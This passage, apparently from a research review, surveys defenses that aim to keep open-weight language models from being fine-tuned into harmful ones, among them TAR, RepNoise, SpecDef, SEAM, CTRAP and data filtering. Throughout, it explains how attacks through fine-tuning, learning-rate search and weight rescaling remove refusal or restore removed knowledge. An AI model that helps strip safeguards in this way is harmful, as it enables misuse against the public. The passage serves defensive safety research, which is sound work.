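For RepNoise, they first shuffled the training examples. The original code always presented them in the same order, so each attack had only one possible outcome. With five random orders, the most harmful run at each of the two higher learning rates produced a model about as harmful as an attacked model with no defense. TAR had the same problem. In each of three attacks from the original paper, the attacker's best of five runs raised hazardous-biology accuracy above 60%, close to the level before unlearning. The published figures were within the range of these runs, so they were accurate but unrepresentative. Because an attacker can train several times and keep the best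 result, the worst case for the defender is more informative than a single run.

Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks succeeded more consistently with a widely used training program than with the defenders' own code, and a minor change to the learning-rate schedule made an unreliable attack on TAR reliable. The first TAR model's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% without any retraining when the questions were put in its usual chat format, so the knowledge had evidently survived the unlearning.

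TAR's developers traced a fault in that model to biology text mistakenly included in the data meant to preserve ordinary ability, and they released a second version. The new version no longer gave better answers in the chat format, but it often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions, such as what microbiology is.

The damage went well beyond biology. The second model scored 4.8% on GSM8K, the grade-school math test, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%, so a developer who checked only MMLU would miss most of the loss. TAR training also weakened refusal. The model gave harmful answers to 32.2% of requests in one test, up from 22.2%, and 18.8% in another, up from 4.3%.

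Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR resisted some attacks. In those runs, the gradients were very large for the first few steps, which probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. A gentler start to training avoided this, and the loss then fell smoothly to zero. The defense seems to have made the beginning of training unstable without making the knowledge much harder to recover. TAR's developers had chosen their loss to avoid a similar weakness.

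They recommend that developers state which attacks a defense covers, rather than concluding that such defenses are worthless. They compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The comparison is flawed because a burglar may have only one attempt at a safe, whereas someone with a downloaded model can restart from the original file as often as they like.

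### TamperBench and TamperTest

Until recently, each research group chose its own attacks, measures and settings, so nobody could compare the defenses fairly. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to the same nine tampering methods. Eight fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth changes the model's internal states as it runs. For each pairing of model and method, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model.

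They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 by whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. They ruled out any setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam, by more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search can produce models that sound harmful but have lost their abilities. In one such case, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

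All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against them. The most damaging method overall was a form of jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on specially constructed harmful prompts. It produced the highest score in 14 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it could change all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, and the other three harmful fine-tuning methods averaged 0.76 to 0.79. Because these averages are so close, a defender would gain very little by blocking only the most damaging method.

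After an attack, safety-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than the corresponding base models, while the reverse was true for Llama 3. Both versions of the Llama models refused about equally often, but the instruction-trained ones seemed to give better answers when they complied. So a model's general competence can raise its harmfulness score after an attack, even if its refusal was no easier to remove.

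Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had already hardened. One defense, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardened model's accuracy on the exam was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Another defense, CRL, left the average under malicious attacks unchanged at 0.85, but reduced the average under harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

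Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to three models. Two of these defenses were described earlier in this section: Booster, which simulates a harmful training step, and RSN-Tune, Zhao and colleagues' method of strengthening safety neurons outside the overlap with ordinary processing. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each of the two defenses left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. RSN-Tune had helped refusal survive math training by avoiding the overlap, but this did not help against deliberate attempts to remove refusal.

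Two defenses did better when the researchers tuned them for a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, the same defenses left every model's harmfulness at 0.82 or higher. Such defenses may therefore be of some use in the safety regime, but not in the security regime.

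The benchmark mostly covers models of up to eight billion weights and defenses that rely on refusal. In a smaller test, two larger models were no more resistant. After harmful LoRA training, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measured resistance throughout an attack, since a model that resists for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails at step 50. At intervals during 500 steps of harmful training, they multiplied a safety score (the error rate on hazardous-biology questions) by a capability score (accuracy on ordinary questions) and combined the products into a single figure. TAR ranked last of eleven models with 0.145, while the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. TAR's safety score was very high, but its capability score averaged only 0.144, which is normally below chance, so it probably often failed to produce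 a valid answer.

Some defenses aim to make a model useless under attack, which a defender would count as a success. But TamperBench found that the TAR model had already lost much of its ability at release, so the protection would also make the model less useful to honest users.

Safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning can fail without any fine-tuning, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

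### How much extra training does a defense cost?

An attacker can eventually retrain all of these models, so a more useful measure is how much training that takes. Rosati and colleagues measured this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the February 2026 paper that introduced the two regimes. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several learning rates and counted the steps before accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions exceeded 60%. ELM is a method for erasing a subject from a model's knowledge.

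| | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | not after 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not after 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR's accuracy was still only 31% after 510 steps, which would make it look very strong if no other rate were tested. At ten times that rate, it passed 60% in about 66 steps. ELM took 23 steps, barely more than the undefended model, which began at 48%.

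The attacker chooses the learning rate, so the smallest number in each row best measures the protection. By that measure, TAR raised the number of steps needed from 10 to 66. Under the immunization conditions, this is weak resistance against an attacker limited to about 65 steps, and almost anyone able to fine-tune an eight-billion-weight model can run more. Each step takes more computing power on a larger model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the computing power and expertise needed to fine-tune the largest open models confine this particular risk mainly to well-resourced actors. But that barrier comes from the model's size, and a defense that adds a few dozen steps raises it only slightly.

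### Why curvature controls the speed of training

The strong effect of the learning rate led Rosati and colleagues to ask what limits it. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight x and equals ½Lx². The constant L is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as x moves. The gradient is Lx, so a training step with learning rate η gives

x ← (1 − ηL) x

If the learning rate η is greater than 2/L, where L is the curvature, each step moves the weight past zero to a point farther from zero than where it started, and training diverges. High curvature therefore requires a low learning rate.

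A model has many directions with different curvatures, but training normally uses a similar learning rate for all of them, so the direction with the highest curvature limits progress in the others. If the curvature L is 10,000 in one direction, the learning rate can't be much above 1/10,000. At that rate, each step in a direction with a curvature of 1 removes only a ten-thousandth of the remaining distance, and halving that distance takes about 6,900 steps.

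For more general losses, L is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient can change. Standard results then give a number of steps k that is sufficient for training to reach a target accuracy ε:

gradient descent: k = L² ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε²

Nesterov's method: k = √(2L ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

Here θ₀ is the starting point and θ* is the solution. Nesterov's method uses momentum from earlier steps, and its formula applies to convex (bowl-shaped) losses. No method that relies only on gradients has a better general rate for such losses. If L rises a hundredfold, the first bound rises 10,000-fold and the second tenfold. Both bounds give a number of steps that is always enough, but an attacker may need fewer, so only experiments can show that a higher L slows an attack. The paper's appendix also derives a bound for gradient descent from the gap in loss rather than the distance between θ₀ and θ*, and that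 bound grows only in proportion to L.

A developer could in principle increase the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ instead, but a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to move it away have failed. A developer could also try to place the model at a point where training gets stuck, but such points are rare and hard to find, and training with some added randomness can escape them. Rosati and colleagues therefore concentrate on curvature.

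### Slowing training without changing the answers

Two models can produce the same outputs even though their losses have different curvature. Suppose a small part of a model multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, so that its output is abx. Changing the weights from a = b = 1 to a = 100 and b = 0.01 leaves every output the same. But if the loss is ½(abx − y)², where y is the desired output, its curvature with respect to b is a²x². For x = 1, the change in weights raises this curvature from 1 to 10,000.

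Rosati and colleagues' defense, SpecDef, does this with whole weight matrices. A matrix stretches some directions of its input more than others, and its singular values are the amounts of stretching. Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature of the loss is at least as large as a product that includes the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix and depends on how well the directions of neighboring matrices line up. A large singular value therefore raises the curvature only if those directions line up well enough.

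SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α, then inserts extra layers that shrink the same directions by the same factor. The model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. Even with α at a billion, benchmark scores changed by no more than about one point. Modifying ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

In tests on a Llama-3.1-8B model already trained with ELM to unlearn hazardous biology, α = 10,000 made ordinary training diverge at all five learning rates, and accuracy stayed below 20%. Protecting refusal was harder, and of the values tested, only α = 1,000,000 made harmful fine-tuning diverge in every run. Training methods that adjust for curvature also failed once α was high enough.

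SpecDef clearly meets the stability condition but not the trainability condition, because it also blocks harmless fine-tuning. People who want to adapt the model to their own language or business would have good reason to undo the defense. SpecDef may suit a developer who wants others to run a model but not retrain it. Even then, it isn't designed to hide its changes from someone who knows what to look for.

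### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues prove the limit mentioned earlier for SpecDef and similar defenses. They first show that a defender can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, assuming that the inputs have a maximum size and that the operations between the matrices have limited slopes and curvatures.

The second part gives the cost of reversing this. Let M be the largest singular value in a network of n layers. The theorem states that an attacker can reduce it to

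M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)n layers, again without changing the model's outputs. If the defender has raised M to 1,000,000, an attacker who triples the number of layers can bring it down to 100. Making the network six times as deep brings it down to 10.

The attacker's work therefore grows linearly with k, while the defender's work shrinks to its kth root. To double the k that the attacker needs, the defender has to square M. That is easy at first, but computers store numbers with limited size and precision, so the defender can't keep squaring M forever.

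In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker needed a model about four times as large to restore training when α was 100,000 in every layer, and about ten times as large when α was 10,000,000. SpecDef had already roughly doubled the original size. In the largest case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. This would inconvenience a hobbyist. For a very large model, a tenfold increase in size could be a serious obstacle, though a state or a large company could pay for it.

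### What the theorem covers and what it leaves open

The proof applies to defenses that leave a model's behavior unchanged and slow its training by raising curvature through the weight matrices. It covers feedforward networks under the stated assumptions, and Rosati and colleagues extend it to common architectures under further technical conditions. They say the result applies more broadly, to any open-weight method that works by making harmful training take longer. That broader claim depends on their argument that distance and inescapable points are not workable alternatives. They support this argument with earlier research but do not prove it.

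RepNoise and TAR change what the model does as well as how it trains, so the theorem does not directly prove that they must fail. The evidence against them comes from Qi and colleagues' experiments, TamperBench and the recovery table. A future defense of the same type could do better in such tests, though its developers would have to explain why an attacker couldn't speed up training again.

Some defenses try to make retraining pointless instead of slow, for example by causing the model to collapse when someone removes its refusal. The theorem does not settle whether these defenses can work. It also does not settle what happens when a model lacks the harmful knowledge altogether, because restoring the speed of training does not supply the missing information.

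In a follow-up paper, however, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that low mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, is not enough on its own to guarantee that an attacker will need many steps to teach a released model a harmful task. Rescaling the weights, as in the example with a and b, changes how fast the model trains but not its mutual information with the task, so any guarantee would have to hold for the fastest version. They construct a model that has no mutual information with the task yet learns it in a single step. In their experiments, rescaling also nearly erased the advantage of a model trained on filtered data. Removing information may still slow attackers down in particular models, because the proof only rules out a general guarantee.

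The remaining options discussed in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* come from conventional computer security. Hardware attestation would let a chip prove that it is running only approved software. Functional encryption would let people compute certain results from encrypted data without seeing the data. Model compilation would turn the model into a program that people can run but can't easily retrain. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* likewise suggests that resistance to unlimited training may need cryptography that prevents unauthorized changes to the weights. These protections would restrict what people can do with a downloaded model, making it less open than today's open-weight releases.

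## Is overlap the reason these defenses fail, and can it help the defender?

An obvious explanation for these failures is that refusal and usefulness share too many weights for a defender to protect one without damaging the other. Ponkshe and colleagues reach this conclusion about defenses that project or filter training updates, which they expect to reduce harmfulness only at a comparable cost in utility. Written out in full, the argument is:

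1. Refusal and usefulness depend on many of the same weights, or the same directions of change.
2. Protecting those shared weights prevents the model from learning useful tasks.
3. Refusal survives further training only if the defender protects those weights.
4. Therefore, any protection strong enough to preserve refusal costs too much usefulness.

### Testing the premises

The overlap is partial, since Wei and colleagues could break most refusals without reducing accuracy. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) adds that the gradients from refusal examples lie mostly in a few directions. A single general refusal example pushes the model in nearly the same direction as a whole batch, which may be why one example can restore lost refusal. This suggests that refusal is concentrated in a few directions, but it doesn't show that refusal is separate from other abilities, because ordinary tasks may need the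 same directions.

The second premise, that protection blocks useful learning, holds for blunt methods but much less for precise ones. Elastic weight consolidation, a softer form of freezing, severely reduced accuracy on an easy task, while SafeGrad's narrower filter reduced performance very little.

The third premise is the weakest. Safety Bottleneck Regularization kept harmful scores low while allowing every weight to change, so a provider can preserve refusal without protecting the shared weights. Protecting those weights also isn't enough, since freezing two thirds of Llama 2's weights did little to preserve refusal after 100 harmless examples. If overlap were the only problem, freezing that many weights should have preserved refusal and severely impaired learning.

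### The rival explanation

These defenses might fail even if refusal had its own separate weights. Many weight settings produce the same behavior, so when a defender freezes some weights, fine-tuning can change others to get the same result. The hazardous capability also remains in the model, so an attacker doesn't have to build it. Fine-tuning only has to reach one of the many settings in which the model is still capable but no longer refuses.

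Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTRAP* that defenses meant to erase harmful knowledge fail because the model keeps its general ability to understand, reason and learn from examples, and can apply it to the attacker's data. In their test on Llama-2-7B, two of these defenses limited harmfulness early in training, but after about 400 steps the defended models were roughly as harmful as an undefended one.

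The earlier toy model shows how the two explanations fit together. If a customer's task used none of the weights behind refusal, a provider could freeze all of those weights without hurting performance on the task. But someone who had downloaded the weights could unfreeze them.

Overlap therefore affects how much utility the model loses when a defender trains it to protect refusal. But an attacker's training can remove refusal with or without overlap.

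### Telling the two apart

The explanations make different predictions, and researchers have already tested some of them.

| Test | Prediction if overlap is the main problem | Prediction if redundancy is the main problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the top refusal weights, including shared ones | Refusal survives but learning suffers | Other weights take over | Refusal is mostly lost |
| Strengthen only the refusal neurons that ordinary processing does not use | Refusal lasts longer | Little difference | Refusal lasts longer through math training, but not under deliberate attack |
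| Constrain the model's behavior on harmful prompts and let all weights move | Learning suffers | Learning continues, because many settings do both jobs | Learning continues |

The middle row combines Zhao and colleagues' math experiment with the attacks in TamperBench, and it separates accidental loss of refusal from deliberate removal. Overlap helps explain why honest customers' models lose refusal by accident, but redundancy explains more of what happens under attack.

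The first test is incomplete because Wei and colleagues did not report how well their partly frozen models learned, and none of these experiments varied overlap while keeping redundancy the same. A cleaner experiment would train several versions of one model to refuse equally well with different amounts of overlap, then fine-tune them all under the same freeze. If overlap is the main problem, the versions with less of it should keep more refusal for the same gain on the new task. If redundancy is the main problem, all the versions should lose refusal at about the same rate.

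### The dilemma and two ways around it

If refusal is separable from usefulness, an attacker can remove or bypass it and keep a useful model. The defender has a different problem if the two are entangled, because protecting refusal then also means restricting changes to weights that honest users need to train. Real models seem to have both problems, since part of refusal is separable and protecting the rest interferes with honest users' training.

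One way around this would be a nonlinear separation. Ponkshe and colleagues looked only for fixed, flat sets of directions. Suppose a model refuses as long as the product of two weights, xy, is above 1, and training starts at x = 2 and y = 1. Changing either weight alone changes the product, so both look critical to safety. Yet training could double x and halve y without affecting refusal, by moving along the curve of settings where the product stays at 2.

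A fixed projection follows this curve only near the starting point, so the defender has to recompute the safe direction as training proceeds, much as SafeGrad does. At the starting point, the product barely changes if x rises by 2 for every 1 that y falls. But if training continues in that direction until y has fallen by 0.8, x is 3.6, y is 0.2 and the product is 0.72, so the model has stopped refusing.

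The other way is to constrain the model's behavior and let its weights change. The defender then doesn't need to know the shape of the safe region, only whether the model still responds to harmful prompts as it did before. Redundancy defeats freezing, but it helps here because many weight settings perform the customer's task. Some of them also preserve refusal, and the defender can use training to search for one.

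Both approaches make the dilemma less severe for a hosted service but do nothing about a motivated holder of open weights.

### Making refusal hard to isolate

Before releasing a model, a developer could try to entangle refusal with usefulness so tightly that an attacker could not remove one without damaging the other. Wei and colleagues suggest making safety-critical weights difficult to isolate, and hope that future training methods will integrate them with the weights for utility. They also propose measuring how brittle a model's refusal is by the sparsity of these safety-critical weights.

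However, refusal and usefulness can share weights without usefulness depending on refusal. Wei and colleagues point out that the Llama 2 models they studied have public base versions with no safety guardrails. A developer would have to create that dependence, because ordinary training does not produce it.

There is some evidence that spreading refusal out helps. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tested a known attack that needs no fine-tuning. It succeeded on 99% of requests with an ordinary Llama-2-7B and 98% with a version hardened against harmful fine-tuning. After they trained the hardened model on 500 more varied refusals, meant to spread the refusal signal across more of each answer, the success rate fell to 36%. They used the attack's default settings, so an attacker who adapted to the change might do better.

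### Models that destroy themselves

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed publishing models that give an attacker no head start on a harmful task. They measured the head start as

benefit = max over f of M(f(θ, D)) − max over f of M(f(θ_r, D))

Here D is the attacker's dataset, f is a training procedure the attacker might try, and M is performance on the harmful task after training. θ is the set of published weights, and θ_r is a set of random weights. If the benefit is zero or less, the attacker might as well train from scratch.

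The experiment used a very small language model and biographies with every pronoun replaced by "they" or "their". The goal was a model that could identify people's professions but resisted learning to identify their gender. During training, the defenders repeatedly simulated up to 16 steps of an attack and adjusted the model so that the attack would fail. An attacker could then try 50 training configurations of up to 1,000 steps each, but did about as well as with a random model. Although the model was called self-destructing, it only failed to learn to identify gender and remained good at identifying professions, which the defenders had trained it to do directly.

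#### SEAM

Wang and colleagues' defense, SEAM, does tie harmful training to a loss of general ability. Before release, the developer solves

minimize over θ: −L_harm(θ) + α L_refuse(θ) + β cos(g_harm(θ), g_useful(θ))

L_harm is the loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign means that training makes those answers less likely. In practice, SEAM uses the logarithm of this loss so that raising it does not badly damage the model. L_refuse is the loss on refusals of the same prompts. g_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, and g_useful is the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. Their cosine is −1 when they point in opposite directions. The main experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.01.

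The cosine term sets the trap. Suppose g_harm is (1, 0) and g_useful is (−0.6, 0.8), so the cosine is −0.6. An attacker's training step of size η moves the weights by −η g_harm. This lowers the loss on harmful answers by about η but raises the loss on useful ones by about 0.6η. The −L_harm term strengthens the trap by starting the model farther from harmful answers, so the attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

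The table shows averages over 20 runs in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples. The harmful score is a classifier's average rating of the answers, from 0 to 100. Ability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score roughly 25%. Before the attack, the harmful score was about 5 with or without SEAM, and ability was 51.6% without SEAM and 50.8% with it.

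| Learning rate | Harmful score, no defense | Ability, no defense | Harmful score, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The SEAM model kept most of its ability and continued to refuse after gentle training, but it produced strings of disconnected words after aggressive training. The coupling between the gradients seems to cause this collapse. When Wang and colleagues reduced β to a hundredth of its usual value, training at a rate of 10⁻⁴ produced a model with a harmful score of 67.5 and an ability of 47.3%.

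SEAM did little harm to honest users' fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on four ordinary tasks, the SEAM model scored between 1.5 points lower and 3.3 points higher than the original. SEAM did more harm to some newer models. It lowered the ability score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 61.5% to 55.2% before anyone attacked it.

Protection was also less complete on the newer models. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmful score exceeds 10 and its ability exceeds 30%. None of their main attacks compromised Llama 2, but two of the 20 runs on other models succeeded. In one, a three-billion-weight Llama 3 model ended with a harmful score of 17.5 and an ability of 40.4%.

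They also found that a destroyed model was very hard to repair. Fifty passes over 10,000 examples raised its ability only from 24.5% to 25.8%. This matters less for open weights than it seems, because an attacker can start again from the original file.

#### CTRAP

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for hosted fine-tuning, where the attacker supplies only data. During safety training, the provider simulates one harmful training step and trains the model so that, after such a step, it would respond to ordinary dialogue by repeating "error". Repeated harmful updates should then push the model toward that collapse, while harmless updates should not.

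Here the harmful score is the percentage of prompt-and-answer pairs that a classifier flags. For Gemma-2-9B, training on 500 harmful examples produced a score of 11.3 with CTRAP and 65.5 without it. The average scores across three models and both purely harmful and mixed data were 4.0 with CTRAP and 25.1 without it. Harmless fine-tuning worked about as well with CTRAP as without it. Average accuracy on math problems was the same (40.7%), and results on two classification tasks differed by less than a point.

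CTRAP's protection weakened with more data. Gemma's score with CTRAP was 2.5 after training on 300 harmful examples and more than four times as high after 500. CTRAP could also harm honest customers. When Yi and colleagues mixed harmful examples into harmless data, the model still moved toward collapse, but more slowly. A business that carelessly scraped a forum for training data might get back a worse model without knowing why.

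### When the attacker wants to keep the model useful

Self-destruction works only if harmful training leads to weights that are no longer useful. The defense makes one way of reaching a capable model that does not refuse harder, but such a model still exists among the possible weight settings because the defense has not removed the underlying capability. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026; the May version of the paper since retitled *A Few Steps Further*) found that developers had tested such defenses against attackers who did not also try to preserve capability, and that the defenses failed against attackers who did.

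Wang and colleagues included a limited test of this kind. SEAM's harmful score stayed at or below 9.4, and the model's ability remained between 43% and 45%. This is a good result, but it comes from one model at one learning rate, and the highest score is only just below their own limit of 10.

Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, but not SEAM, in the October version of their paper. They found that a model with CTRAP can become harmful without collapsing, even when the attacker makes no effort to preserve capability. In Zephyr-7B, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while capability fell only from 57% to 50%.

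Another defense, VAA, did hold on Zephyr, keeping harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the VAA model's ability was 42.5% at release, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. The entanglement argument predicts this trade-off, although it did not appear with every defense or every model.

### Raising the attacker's costs

The defenders' best reply is that a breakable defense can still be worthwhile. Henderson and colleagues wanted to increase the computing power, data and talent that misuse requires, as an added layer of protection for when access restrictions fail, as they did when the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* formalizes the same idea as "weak resistance".

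This is a reasonable case for using such defenses on a hosted service. A customer whose model collapses has paid for a useless result and must pay again to retry, and the provider could treat repeated collapses as a warning sign. The same case applies to people who download a model and follow a standard recipe without understanding why it fails.

The deterrent is weaker for open weights because it applies only to the first person who breaks a defense and publishes the result. The limit theorem also implies that slower training is a weak deterrent to an informed attacker.

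Attackers can also choose a different model. Henderson and colleagues point out that access restrictions stop being effective once an equally capable model is openly available. Self-destructing models have the same limitation. However well the trap works, it increases an attacker's effort only by the difference between breaking it and using the best available model without one.

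## Does removing hazardous capabilities hold up better?

Capability removal aims to eliminate hazardous knowledge or skills from the model, whereas self-destructing models keep them in the weights and are designed to make them hard to reach. If removal succeeds, a model whose refusal has been stripped away will still lack the ability to fulfill hazardous requests.

Restoring a removed capability should take far more data than removing refusal, because the fine-tuner has to teach the model what it no longer knows. Refusal is one behavior that covers many subjects, so ten examples of compliance can get a model to answer thousands of questions it already had the knowledge to answer. But a model that learns the capital of Peru still doesn't know the capital of Mongolia. If it lacks 10,000 facts, the fine-tuner needs text that contains most of them and enough training for the model to absorb it.

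In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this difference by fine-tuning models on general Wikipedia articles. Such articles can bring back hidden knowledge but contain little that could replace missing knowledge. Some models had learned hazardous biology and then gone through circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states for harmful text. Fine-tuning quickly removed their protection. Others had never read the hazardous text, and their scores on hazardous biology did not rise.

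### Filtering the pretraining data

Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so the natural way to keep a subject out of a model is to keep it out of the pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter for this. They used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to list the key terms in 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology, then ran a text search that flagged any pretraining document containing at least two of those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents were not flagged and needed no further check. A small classifier then separated the flagged documents that were about hazardous biology from those that only used some of the same words. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

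O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on all the data. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage of more specialized text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and dropped about 5% of the documents there. These models are weaker than other open models of similar size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions, and used their remaining computing time for filtering experiments.

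The WMDP questions are also easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder sets. For the first, they removed every question that three other language models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they compared how probable the model found each answer on its own, without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second set. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as the models with circuit breaking.

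Filtering held up much better than circuit breaking under attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier defenses had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the best post-training method in the comparison. They also did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of reading, common sense and non-biological exam subjects.

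O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by mixing false information about hazardous biology into the training data. This did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

#### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering removes knowledge, but it doesn't reliably make a model less willing to cause harm. Other researchers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested models of this kind and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can be insulting or attempt a harmful task without precise facts, whereas a particular scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. If they are right, capability removal can address only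 harms that depend on specialized knowledge, and developers still need refusal for the rest.

A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was removed from its pretraining data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, from the pretraining text. The resulting models responded better to refusal training on medical questions than an unfiltered model did.

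### How much does relearning cost?

A model can use facts it never learned if someone puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, then tested models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring for a more capable model, which might find and combine many papers that the user could not understand.

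An attacker can also keep training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text. Obtaining the text is probably the larger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute.

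Developers of several open biological models have left out viral data as a safeguard. In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which read sequences of amino acids instead of words, with and without viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins predicted them less well but predicted other proteins about as well. Further training on the missing sequences, which come from a public database, restored the lost performance. The computing for this cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which has three billion weights, and less for smaller ones. Filtering alone is therefore very cheap to undo when the missing data are public.

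Developers may be able to make removed capabilities harder to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of pretraining and, once every 50 steps, took a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to make each model as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens with this extra suppression, 0.10 million with filtering alone, and 0.15 million with filtering followed by RMU, the unlearning method that was quickly undone in the earlier tests. Suppression's advantage over filtering alone, about twentyfold at this size, grew with model size. But two million tokens is only about as much text as twenty books, and on medical exam questions, the suppressed model was no better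 protected after the attack than one with token-level filtering.

### Confining knowledge to weights that a developer can erase

Filtering depends on labels, which are inaccurate when produced cheaply. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud, et al., 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is relevant. A developer who wants to catch nearly everything therefore discards a lot of good data.

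Shilov and colleagues propose Selective Gradient Masking, which keeps the hazardous text but controls where the model stores what it learns. The developer reserves a small share of the weights and handles the training text in three ways:

- Hazardous text runs through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that is clearly safe runs through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
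- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently, which should erase the hazardous knowledge.

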